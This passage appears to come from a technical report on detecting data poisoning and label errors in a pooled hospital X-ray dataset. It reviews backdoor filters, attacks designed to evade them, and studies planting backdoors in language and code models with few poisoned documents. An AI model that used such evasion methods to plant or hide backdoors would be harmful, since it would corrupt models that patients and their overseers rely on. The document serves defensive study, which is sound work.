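| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

Both filters failed in the last row, although the backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time. Clustering probably failed because Tamang's program ignores any group that holds more than 35 per cent of a label's records, and here half the records were poisoned. Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the formula suggests a reason. When half the records are poisoned, the mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both get about the same squared score. The fourth column generally declines as poison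 takes up more of the label, which fits this explanation.

The scores in that column also make the filters look better than they are. In one X-ray run, 235 images (5 per cent) were poisoned. Spectral signatures scored 0.941, but the 235 images it ranked most suspicious included only 31 per cent of the poisoned ones. Tamang also tried combining the filters, but removing only the images that both flagged lowered the share of poison caught in that run from 100 per cent to 62 per cent.

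On clean CIFAR-10 data, false alarms depended on the random seed. In five training runs that differed only in their seed, clustering flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. On clean X-rays, it flagged nothing in any run. A similar false alarm in the hospitals' pool would affect about 6,000 records.

The X-ray result is encouraging for the hospitals, but it covers an easier case than theirs. Even in Tamang's lowest setting, poison made up 4 per cent of the target label, about 17 times its share in the hospitals' pool. The square also covered more than 1 per cent of each small image, and nobody had designed the poison to get past the filters.

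The results for language models are worse. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on models that summarise Python functions. The triggers were lines of code or variable names that didn't change what the function did, and they made the model output a fixed false summary. Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the filter against nine attacks. By their count, another version did better than the usual one against six of them. For one kind of trigger, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack still worked every time after the usual filter, but only 4 per cent of the time after the best one. With 10 per cent poisoned in the same way, the attack worked 99 per cent of the time even after the best filter.

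Le and colleagues knew the triggers, so they could test each cleaned model for the backdoor and identify the best version. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. The right setting also depended on the amount of poison, which an operator wouldn't know either. At 1 per cent poison, scoring along ten or more directions reduced the attack's average success rate to 11 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for three or fewer. At 5 and 10 per cent, fewer directions worked slightly better.

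Another experiment used a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and three attacks with 1 per cent poison. After the improved filter was applied, more than 99.9 per cent of the remaining data were clean, yet the attacks still worked 12.5, 50 and 100 per cent of the time. These round figures suggest that there were few test cases, so the exact percentages may not mean much.

Some poison has no trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job, and left the task descriptions unchanged. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could reliably separate the poison from the clean data on any of three code models. An equivalent attack on the hospitals would relabel the pneumonia scans of one kind of patient as healthy without adding a mark.

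*GradSentry* (2026) looks at gradients instead of activations. It computes how each training example would change the model's weights, then scores how evenly that change spreads over different directions. In its experiments, the changes from poisoned examples spread more evenly than those from clean ones. The method sets its threshold from the scores, so users may not have to guess the amount of poison. The evidence so far comes from the method's developers and covers only fine-tuning.

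### What a blind operator has to guess

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both need an estimate of the amount of poison. The table below shows how a wrong estimate would affect the five hospitals' data in the best possible case, where spectral signatures ranks all 400 poisoned scans above every clean one. The filter removes the same number of scans from each label because the attacker's choice of label is unknown. After the relabelling, 19,600 scans are labelled "pneumonia".

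| Expected poison | Removed from each label | Poison left | Clean scans lost | Share of pneumonia scans lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 250 | 150 | 0.8% |
| 400 | 600 | 0 | 800 | 3% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 11,600 | 31% |

The 250 poisoned scans that the low guess leaves in the data could be enough for a working backdoor. One of Hayase and colleagues' clean-label attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time with 62 poisoned images, although in a much smaller dataset. The high guess isn't unreasonable either, since it amounts to a tenth of one hospital's records, but it would remove nearly a third of the cases the model most needs to learn from.

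Even with the correct guess, the filter can remove every example of a rare group. Suppose 500 of the pneumonia scans show a fungal infection that looks unlike the others. The pneumonia label contains no poison, so the direction of greatest spread reflects a real difference between patients, which may well be the difference between fungal pneumonia and the rest. The filter removes 600 scans from this label, which could include all 500. Those patients make up 0.25 per cent of the pool, so even if the model then got all of them wrong, average accuracy on similar data would fall by at most 0.25 percentage points. Tran and colleagues tested a label made of two distinct groups by merging cats and dogs into "pets", and the filter still found nearly all the poison. But both groups were large, and they counted only the remaining poison, not the clean images lost from each group.

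The retraining test for clusters might make the same mistake. A model trained without examples of fungal pneumonia might classify 350 of the 500 scans as healthy and 150 as pneumonia. The test would treat the group as poison, because the new model's predictions differ from most of the labels. Clean-label poison could pass the test, because its labels are right and the new model's predictions would probably match them.

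As a safeguard, the code can count removals by recorded diagnosis, age group and hospital, and stop before it deletes more than, say, a tenth of any group. This works only for groups that the records identify. A hostile hospital could also hide poisoned records in a protected group by giving them a rare diagnosis code.

SCAn avoids the guess about the amount of poison but needs clean reference data. Tang and colleagues mostly used 10 per cent of the training set, which would be 20,000 scans for the hospitals, but 0.3 per cent, or 600 scans, was enough in one test. The reference set doesn't have to be perfectly clean, as SCAn still worked when 17 per cent of the images in each class were contaminated. But if each of the five hospitals supplied a fifth of the set, the hostile one could contaminate 20 per cent. A public collection would avoid this if its scans resembled the hospitals' own.

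The filters also rely on labels, because they compare records that have the same label. The hospital that takes its labels from billing codes might have 1,000 pneumonia scans labelled "healthy" by mistake. These could form a larger group than the 400 poisoned scans, and the filter could use all 600 removals on them. Losing them does little harm, but the backdoor would survive. Generated text usually has no small set of labels to sort records by, so the filter may have to treat very different texts as one group.

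### The cost of running them in a GPU enclave

None of the filter experiments described above ran inside an enclave, so estimates of the filters' speed and leakage there have to come from other work. Someone else may have run such a filter in an enclave.

Most of the extra computation probably comes from training twice. If the hospitals' model takes 20 hours to train, a filtered model takes about 40, plus one pass through the data to collect activations. Activation clustering's retraining test adds another training run for each suspicious group. A smaller or briefly trained network could do the filtering with less computation, but it might not learn the trigger well enough to amplify it.

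The memory needed to store activations depends on the layer. Tamang's network produced 8,192 activations per CIFAR-10 image, and at that size the hospitals' 200,000 scans would need about 6.6 gigabytes. Larger networks can produce 100,000 activations per image in a late layer, which would take 80 gigabytes. Averaging over positions in the image greatly reduces the memory needed but may dilute a small trigger. For spectral signatures, the program can also process the scans in batches and keep only a running covariance matrix, which takes about 270 megabytes for 8,192 activations. *GradSentry* has a harder memory problem, because a full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights.

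Tamang's first program ran out of memory on matrices of just 5,000 by 8,192, although the machine had plenty free. Switching to another routine for finding singular vectors fixed the problem. The hospitals should test their code on public data of the same size before they seal anything.

The enclave should add much less time than the second training run. Chen and colleagues found that the sandbox in their system, Citadel++, added 3.6 per cent to the time taken to train a language-type model, or about 45 minutes on a 20-hour run. Chantasantitam and colleagues' figure of less than 11 per cent covers their system for recording what the machine did to the data. Neither figure isolates the slowdown from the GPU's own protection. Much of that slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way between the processor and the GPU, so a filter that keeps its activations on the GPU should run faster than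 one that copies them back and forth.

Filtering can also leak information through timing and memory access. The clearest leak occurs if the second training run reads only the remaining scans from disk. The machine's operator can then see which encrypted files the enclave no longer opens, and so learns which records the filter removed and whose they were. K-means takes more rounds on some data than on others, and retraining time depends on how many records it flags. Spectral signatures always removes the same number of records, so it reveals less.

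The program can close these particular leaks with a modest amount of extra computation. It can read every scan in the second run and give the removed ones a weight of zero, and it can run k-means for a fixed number of rounds. It also has to choose the top scorers with a sorting method whose steps don't depend on the scores. The hospitals should check that the agreed code does all three before releasing their keys.

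## Experiments with poisons designed to pass the filters

Most of the filter experiments so far used poisons that were not designed to get past the filter. A hostile hospital that has read the agreed code would design its poison to evade the filter, and researchers have tested several ways of doing this.

### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label poison works because a change too faint for a person to notice can greatly change a network's activations for an image. Suppose the hostile hospital wants the model to classify one pneumonia patient as healthy. It takes a healthy person's scan and alters it slightly, until a network's activations for it resemble those for the patient's scan. The label "healthy" is still correct, but a model trained on the altered scan learns to treat activations of that kind as healthy, and the patient's own unaltered scan produces them too.

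Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested an attack on transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network already trained on other data. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, they found that a single altered image could control the model's answer for a chosen picture. When they trained the whole network instead, the attack took about 50 images. The hospitals may well use transfer learning, because it needs less data and computation.

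Training from random starting weights is harder to attack because the attacker can't know in advance what the activations will be. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first clean-label attack that works in this case. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) then attacked models trained this way on the full ImageNet collection, altering only a small fraction of the images. Each of its poisoned images pushes the model's weights in the direction that would make the model misclassify the chosen picture.

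These three attacks each target a particular picture, whereas the clean-label backdoor in *Narcissus* (2022) works on any picture that carries the trigger. The attacker poisons at most 0.05 per cent of the training data. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the backdoor worked 99.7 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, where that share is 25 of 50,000 images. Pan, Zeng and colleagues also ran seven older filters on the data. Six, including spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering, found none of the 25 poisoned images, and the seventh found three. The same share of the hospitals' pool would be 100 scans, or 0.25 per cent of the hostile hospital's contribution.

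People do little better than the filters. For *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 experts from data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. The experts missed about 8 per cent of the images with only a wrong label and 11 per cent of those with both a wrong label and an altered picture. When only the picture had been altered, they missed more than 86 per cent. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90 per cent of the poisoned ones. A radiologist with a full-size scan might do better than someone looking at 32 by 32 pixels, but the hospitals seem to lose little protection against this kind of poison by not being able to look at the images.

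### Passing filters that remove outliers

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison to pass five filters at once. Each filter discards the most unusual 5 per cent of the records with each label, but they measure "unusual" differently:

- distance from the label's average
- distance from that average along the line between the two labels' averages
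- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the main directions in which the data vary
- distance to the fifth-nearest record

To get past a filter that removes records far from their nearest neighbours, the attacker puts the poisoned records close together. Koh and colleagues prove that for common linear classifiers with two labels, an attacker can do as much damage with all the poison at two points as with any more varied set. A duplicate check would remove exact copies, though probably not copies with small variations.

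Clustering doesn't help against a filter based on distance from the average, because a few records hardly move the average of a large dataset. The attacker instead searches only among records that the filter would accept, and picks the ones that do the most damage. This is slow if the attacker has to work out how each candidate affects the trained model. Koh and colleagues sped this up by choosing a bad model first and then looking for records that would make training produce it. On the Enron emails, this cut the time to reach 17 per cent test error from 286 minutes to 27 seconds.

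Against whichever of the five filters worked best, the best attack with 3 per cent poison raised the error on Enron spam detection from 3 to 24 per cent and on IMDB film reviews from 12 to 29 per cent. The error rose only from 1 to 8 per cent on photographs of dogs and fish, and barely changed on handwritten ones and sevens. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far any single record can move the model, generally made the error worse because the model then fitted the clean records less well.

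These experiments all concern linear models and attacks that lower overall accuracy. Koh and colleagues leave open whether their methods work on neural networks. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that attacks of this kind also defeat spectral signatures and activation clustering, and proposes a training method that tolerates poison instead of filtering it out.

### Hiding the poison among the activations

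Qi and colleagues designed an attack that keeps poisoned records from separating from clean ones in a network's activations. Training amplifies a trigger that always comes with the same label, so the attacker also plants the trigger on some correctly labeled records. In the hospitals' pool, some pneumonia scans with the bright square would carry the label "healthy" and others "pneumonia". The network can't fit both labels from the square alone, so it has to combine the square with the ordinary features of the scan. The poisoned scans' activations then look more like those of clean scans.

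This also weakens the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts faint or partial triggers that vary from record to record in the training data, and uses the full trigger only on the finished model. None of this requires control over training.

Qi and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on CIFAR-10, one with a faint picture blended over the whole image and one with small patches. Each used 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3 per cent of the data, plus 150 or 300 correctly labelled ones that also carried the trigger. The "ordinary" columns below show how each filter did against 150 mislabelled images with the same kind of trigger but without the disguise.

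| Filter | Blended, ordinary: poison removed | Blended, adaptive: poison removed | Backdoor success afterwards | Patches, ordinary: poison removed | Patches, adaptive: poison removed | Backdoor success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | – | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% |
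| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 92.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 94.7% | 0% | 94.8% |

"Backdoor success afterwards" refers to the adaptive versions, after retraining on the filtered data. The models classified 91.4 to 91.6 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 92.0 per cent for a model trained without poison, so an accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

The attack needs both the correctly labelled trigger images and the faint, varied triggers. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67 per cent of the blended poison. With those images but without the faint, varied triggers, SPECTRE removed 28 per cent, and the backdoor worked only 52 per cent of the time even before filtering.

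The disguise begins to fail at around 1,000 mislabelled images, because the trigger is then common enough for the network to learn a strong response to it anyway. The hospitals' example has 400 poisoned scans in a pool four times the size of CIFAR-10, so the disguise would probably still work there. Results also vary with the data and the network. On photographs of traffic signs, spectral signatures removed 43 per cent of the blended poison and 74 per cent of the patches, but also discarded 18 and 25 per cent of the clean images respectively. With a different network on CIFAR-10, it removed more than half of both kinds of poison. SPECTRE, the strongest filter against ordinary poison, removed none of the adaptive poison in any of these further tests.

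### Numbers instead of percentages

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the percentage of data poisoned, which security researchers usually use to describe an attack, is the wrong measure for language models. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

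The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller dataset, is closer to what a consortium would do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and differed little between datasets with 1,000 clean examples and those with 100,000. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

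Souly and colleagues did not filter the poisoned data before training, and they tested only a few simple backdoors. One backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened when training continued on clean text. The study also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. Image models may behave differently.

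If the result holds more widely, it supports Manoj and Blum's proof, and any percentage limit gets weaker as datasets grow. With a limit of 1 per cent suspicious records, a hospital with 40,000 records can include 400 poisoned ones and still pass, and a hospital group with 400,000 can include 4,000, although neither needs more than a few hundred. A filter that removes the most suspicious 1 per cent of the pool would instead delete too many records, taking 20,000 from a pool of 2 million to catch the same 250.

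The guarantee for spectral signatures also weakens, because the distance it requires between clean and poisoned activations grows as the poisoned share shrinks. If the number of poisoned records stays at 400 while the pool grows tenfold, that distance more than triples. Scoring each hospital's records separately avoids this, because adding hospitals doesn't change the poisoned share of any one contribution.

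The hospitals could instead limit the number of suspicious records, but the limit would have to be very low. Pan and colleagues count a filter as having failed if more than 30 poisoned images remain, because that many can make a backdoor work more than 30 per cent of the time. But a filter that wrongly flags 0.34 per cent of clean records would flag 136 of an honest hospital's 40,000, so a limit of 30 would reject every hospital.

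### Newer detectors

That false-alarm rate comes from testing ASSET, Pan and colleagues' detector, against Narcissus. ASSET trains a network to have a low loss on a small set of images known to be clean and a high loss on the suspect data. For clean records the two goals roughly cancel out, but nothing keeps the loss low on poisoned ones, so it ends up high. An extra step first picks out the records most likely to be poisoned and raises the loss only on those, which helps when there is very little poison. ASSET sets its own cut-off from the losses, so nobody has to guess how much poison there is.

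In the Narcissus test, ASSET found 23 of the 25 poisoned images, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.7 to 9.7 per cent. It also removed about 170 clean images. In transfer learning, it found 97 per cent of the poison on average, compared with 47 per cent for spectral signatures and 70 per cent for SPECTRE, which did worse because clean and poisoned images overlap more in a network already trained on other data.

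Pan and colleagues then attacked their own detector. They altered each poisoned image to lower its loss under a trained copy of ASSET, then ran the detector on the altered data. They tested one attacker who knew everything, including the architecture of the networks inside ASSET, and another who knew the method and the data but had to guess the architecture.

| Type of backdoor | Ordinary poison: detected | Adaptive, architecture unknown: detected | Adaptive, everything known: detected | Backdoor success after filtering, everything known |
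|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.5% | 99.7% | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 8.4% |
| Warped image | 90.7% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 11.4% |
| Different trigger for each image | 95.6% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 22.5% |
| Clean-label: Label Consistent | 96.2% | 98.6% | 41.4% | 20.3% |
| Clean-label: Sleeper Agent | 96.6% | 96.4% | 85.4% | 2.4% |
| Clean-label: Narcissus | 92.0% | 100% | 36.0% | 5.5% |

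An attacker who knew everything could hide a lot of poison, but disguising it often made the backdoor less effective. The altered Narcissus images worked only 25 per cent of the time even with no filter. Only the fixed patch still succeeded more than half the time after filtering. Pan and colleagues could cut its success rate to 3 per cent by training the model to unlearn the records that ASSET had flagged. In the Label Consistent test, the same step lowered ordinary accuracy to 71 per cent because ASSET had wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the clean images. I would treat these figures as an upper estimate of ASSET's strength, since its developers designed the attacks and an outsider might find better ones.

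ASSET needs about 1,000 clean images to start from, and nobody can pick them out by hand inside an enclave. META-SIFT, by Zeng and colleagues, looks for them automatically. It searches for the split of the data where a model trained on one part performs worst on the other. Poisoned records conflict with clean ones, so they tend to end up in the part the model gets wrong, and META-SIFT keeps the records that fall most consistently in the training part. On CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones under each of twelve attacks.

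The purity of the clean set matters a great deal. When Zeng and colleagues put one poisoned image among the 100 clean ones used by another detector, the share of poison it caught fell from 99.95 to 3 per cent. The twelve attacks already existed and were not designed to fool META-SIFT, and a hospital that had read the code could obviously aim to get one bad scan into the clean set. The selected scans may also be mostly typical, and a detector that relies on them could then mistake rare diseases for poison.

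Combining filters helps only if they work differently. Koh and colleagues' attacks pass five outlier filters, and Qi and colleagues' attack passes four filters that use activations, so adding another filter of the same type would probably achieve little. Qi and colleagues also tried methods that repair the trained model. One, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It cut the success rate of the adaptive patches from 97.5 to 2.2 per cent, but the blended version still succeeded 72 per cent of the time. Another method brought both rates below 20 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy from about 92 to 81 per cent.

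### A known filter and hidden data

The hostile hospital knows the filter but can't see the other four hospitals' records. The experiments suggest that a backdoor attacker gains more from knowing the filter than it loses from not seeing those records.

Pan and colleagues' comparison gives the clearest evidence of how much an attacker gains by knowing the filter. Both of their attackers could see all the training data and the clean reference images. Hiding only the architecture from the attacker raised the detection rate from 36 to 100 per cent for Narcissus, and from 61 to 99.7 per cent for the fixed patch. However, ASSET wrongly flagged 47 per cent of the clean images in one of the tests with a hidden architecture.

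Secrecy protects some filters much more than others. Koh and colleagues tested attackers who were wrong about the defender's loss function or training algorithm. The filter based on a trained model's loss became much more effective, but the attacks still worked against the other four, which don't depend on how the final model learns. Secrecy would also do little against the attack by Qi and colleagues, because it exploits an assumption that all four filters share, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the enclave runs.

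The evidence on hidden data is less direct, because none of these experiments tests the same filter-aware attack while varying only how much of the other data the attacker can see. But several successful attacks need very little of that data. Narcissus requires only examples of the class that the attacker wants the model to predict, and the hostile hospital has plenty of healthy scans of its own. The success rate of Narcissus was 30 to 64 times that of earlier clean-label attacks that used the whole training set. Koh and colleagues point out that one earlier backdoor attack took its poisoned examples from an outside dataset, without any knowledge of the training set.

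Souly and colleagues found that the success of poisoning a language model depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. If the same holds for X-ray models, the hospital doesn't have to guess how far the other 160,000 records would dilute its own. It can rehearse the attack on its own 40,000 records, find out how many poisoned scans it needs, and expect roughly the same number to work in the full pool. It could also add some extra scans in case the full pool requires more.

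Hiding the data probably gives more protection against attempts to lower the model's overall accuracy, because Koh and colleagues' attacks of that kind used the clean training data and the test data. But a hospital whose patients resemble the others' could substitute its own records.

Instead of publishing the whole filter or keeping it secret, the hospitals could publish its code with a list of network architectures and have the enclave pick one at random after everyone has sealed their data. Honest hospitals could still review every line, but the hostile one wouldn't know which architecture the filter would use, much like Pan and colleagues' less informed attacker. It could try to design poison that passes with every architecture on the list. Pan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well that would work, because it paired one guessed architecture with one real one. A random choice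 also wouldn't stop the attack by Qi and colleagues, which got all of its patch poison past SPECTRE with each of the three architectures they tried.

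## Experiments on finding wrong labels without reading the records

Ordinary labelling mistakes, which make the filters against poisoned data less reliable, are probably common. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3 to 5 per cent of everyday readings and disagree with each other nearly 25 per cent of the time on some tasks. Nobody can reread the five hospitals' pooled scans, but the agreed code can train a model and look for labels that are unlikely given the model's predictions.

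### Confident learning step by step

The best-known method of this kind is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe and which anyone can run with the free software package Cleanlab. It works like this:

1. Split the records into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw it. A model that had trained on the record might simply have memorised a wrong label.
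2. For each label, take the records that carry it and average the probability that the model gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each record, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the record's likely true label. If no label reaches its threshold, leave the record out of the count.
4. Put the counts in a table of given labels against likely true labels, and scale each row to match the number of records with that given label. The table then estimates how many labels are wrong, and in which direction.
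5. Remove the suspects. The default version removes every record whose likely true label differs from its given one. Another version, called prune by class, removes the estimated number of errors from each label, starting with the records whose given label has the lowest probability.
6. Train the final model on the remaining records.

Suppose the pool held only ten scans.

| Scan | Given label | Probability of pneumonia | Probability of healthy | Likely true label |
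|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.05 | Pneumonia |
| 2 | Pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.10 | Pneumonia |
| 3 | Pneumonia | 0.85 | 0.15 | Pneumonia |
| 4 | Pneumonia | 0.45 | 0.55 | Not counted |
| 5 | Pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.90 | Healthy |
| 6 | Healthy | 0.05 | 0.95 | Healthy |
| 7 | Healthy | 0.10 | 0.90 | Healthy |
| 8 | Healthy | 0.15 | 0.85 | Healthy |
| 9 | Healthy | 0.25 | 0.75 | Healthy |
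| 10 | Healthy | 0.80 | 0.20 | Pneumonia |

The threshold for "pneumonia" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.10, which is 0.65. The threshold for "healthy" is 0.73. Scans 5 and 10 reach the threshold for the opposite label, so the default version removes them. The model also rates scan 4 as more likely "healthy", but its probability of 0.55 is below 0.73, so scan 4 stays. A simpler rule that removes every record where the model's prediction differs from the label would have removed it.

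The method counted four of the five scans labelled "pneumonia", three as pneumonia and one as healthy. Scaling that row up to all five scans gives 1.25 wrong labels. The other row gives 1, so the method estimates that 2.25 of the ten labels are wrong.

The split in step 1 has to keep related records together. *Machine learning detection of small Strombolian eruptions in noisy multitemporal infrared images* puts all images of one eruption in the same part, because otherwise the model becomes too confident and Cleanlab finds fewer errors. The hospital that exported 3,000 patients twice would cause the same problem if the code didn't remove the duplicates first.

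### How many flags people confirmed

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after changing 20 or 40 per cent of the labels at random, with some changes more likely than others. The default version found 84 to 91 per cent of the wrong labels, and 67 to 78 per cent of the labels it flagged were actually wrong. Removing the flagged images raised a model's accuracy from about 79 per cent to 91 per cent when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, and from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent when 40 per cent were wrong. When 70 per cent were wrong, accuracy stayed below 42 per cent even after cleaning.

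Real mistakes are harder to confirm because nobody has the right answers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten well-known test sets and paid five reviewers to check each flagged item. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average across the ten sets, the reviewers confirmed 51 per cent of the flags. The last column below gives the share of flags where most reviewers chose the model's suggested label instead.

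| Test set | Content | Flags checked | Label wrong | Model's suggestion right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 20% | 7% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 75% | 42% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 24% |

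A blind check can't include this human step, so it has to treat all the flags alike. Its operator also can't tell whether the data are more like MNIST, where 85 per cent of the flags were false alarms, or more like 20news. Some false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled examples, such as a photograph of a runway taken from inside an aeroplane. The equivalent in the hospitals' pool would be a correctly labelled case of a rare form of pneumonia.

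The 2021 study checked only flagged items, so it can't show how many wrong labels the method missed. Larson and Leach (2026) could measure this in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* because they reviewed all 400,000 pages of a collection of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. In the 40,000 test pages, 11.8 per cent of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the predictions of eleven models. Depending on the model, 40 to 57 per cent of the flags were right, similar to the 2021 result. However, the flags covered only 10 to 23 per cent of the wrong labels.

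The likely reason is that many of the mistakes follow a pattern. The review moved 3,878 pages out of the "letter" category, and 3,253 of them were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels. The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors, which fits this explanation.

### Newer detectors

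Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared confident learning with many other detectors in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. They had each detector flag as many records as there were wrong labels, then measured the share of wrong labels it missed. The most consistent detector averages the model's predictions throughout training, then ranks records by how strongly the averages favour another label over the recorded one. It needs only one training run, because a model usually learns the general pattern before it memorises individual mistakes. The table compares this detector with the prune-by-class version of confident learning.

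| Data | Wrong labels | Missed by confident learning | Missed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, spread over all other classes | 9% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, always to one particular class | 33% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, spread over all other classes | 14% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, always to one particular class | 63% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, labels combined from several people | 9%, real mistakes | 37% | 23% |
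| Clothing photographs from the web | 38%, real mistakes | 38% | 28% |
| Foetal heart recordings | 20%, random | 41% | 31% |

In the image sets, both detectors missed more of the real mistakes than of the artificial errors spread over all other classes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a similar gap for software that locates objects in pictures. The heart recordings are the only medical data in the table. With just 1,700 training records, they were hard for both detectors even though the errors were random.

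In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) find wrong labels using a model that has already memorised them. For each record, they compute which of the model's weights the record would change, but not by how much. For example, a sick patient's scan labelled "healthy" produces a pattern unlike that of either group. The program flags a record if its pattern fits better with the label swapped.

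In eleven tests on images by Li and colleagues, who developed this method, 94 per cent of its flags were right on average, against 85 per cent for confident learning. Confident learning gave a better estimate of the number of wrong labels. When they moved 40 per cent of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to a similar class, 95 per cent of the new method's flags were right, compared with 56 per cent for confident learning.

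The new method did much worse on text. In most of the text tests, about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, but the method flagged only 1 to 12 per cent of the records once the models had memorised the labels. After a single pass through the data, it flagged 40 to 47 per cent of the records on three of the four text datasets. A consortium that pools text should therefore probably run such a check early in training.

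For medical images, Chaudhry and colleagues fit a bell-shaped distribution to each label's activations and flag records that fit the other label's distribution better. They report that this method finds many more of the wrong labels than Cleanlab and that its flags are no less accurate.

The methods also differ in how much computing time they need. If the hospitals' model takes 20 hours to train, confident learning with the data split into four parts adds about 60 hours, because it trains four models, each on three quarters of the data. Shorter training runs would reduce this. At the speed Li and colleagues report, their check would take 9 to 18 minutes for 200,000 scans.

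### Slips, conventions and deliberate flips

Confident learning works best on random slips, such as a clerk clicking the wrong box for 2 per cent of patients. Northcutt and colleagues prove that it finds exactly the wrong labels if three conditions hold. The chance of a mistake must depend only on the patient's true class. Truly healthy patients must be more likely than sick ones to get the label "healthy", and likewise for pneumonia. The model's probabilities must also be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of each threshold. Random slips meet the first two conditions, and because they follow no pattern, the model can learn little from them except by memorising them.

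Suppose four of the five hospitals follow a diagnostic convention that counts a small patch in one lung as pneumonia, and the fifth does not. If each hospital has 1,000 such scans, 80 per cent of them are labelled "pneumonia", and a model with accurate probabilities will give each scan a probability of about 0.8 for that label. Confident learning will then flag all 1,000 of the fifth hospital's scans as mislabelled if the threshold for "pneumonia" is 0.75, but none of them if it is 0.85.

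The fifth hospital could be right, for instance if most of the patches are old scars. The check would then remove 1,000 correct labels and keep 4,000 wrong ones, because it can only measure whether a label agrees with most of the data.

The model might also learn to recognise the hospital. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on only the identification codes stamped on their pages, and it still got the category right 69 per cent of the time. If the fifth hospital's machine prints a mark on its scans, the model could learn a separate rule for scans with that mark. The check would then find no disagreement, and the finished model would give different diagnoses for the same patch depending on which machine scanned it.

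None of these experiments pools data from sites with different conventions. The document collection probably comes closest, because its errors follow a pattern, and confident learning missed most of those errors.

In the bright-square attack, the hostile hospital deliberately labels 400 pneumonia scans "healthy". Splitting the data into four random parts doesn't help much. Each model trains on three parts and checks the fourth, so it sees about 300 of these scans in training and learns that the square means "healthy". It then predicts "healthy" for the other 100, which matches their false labels.

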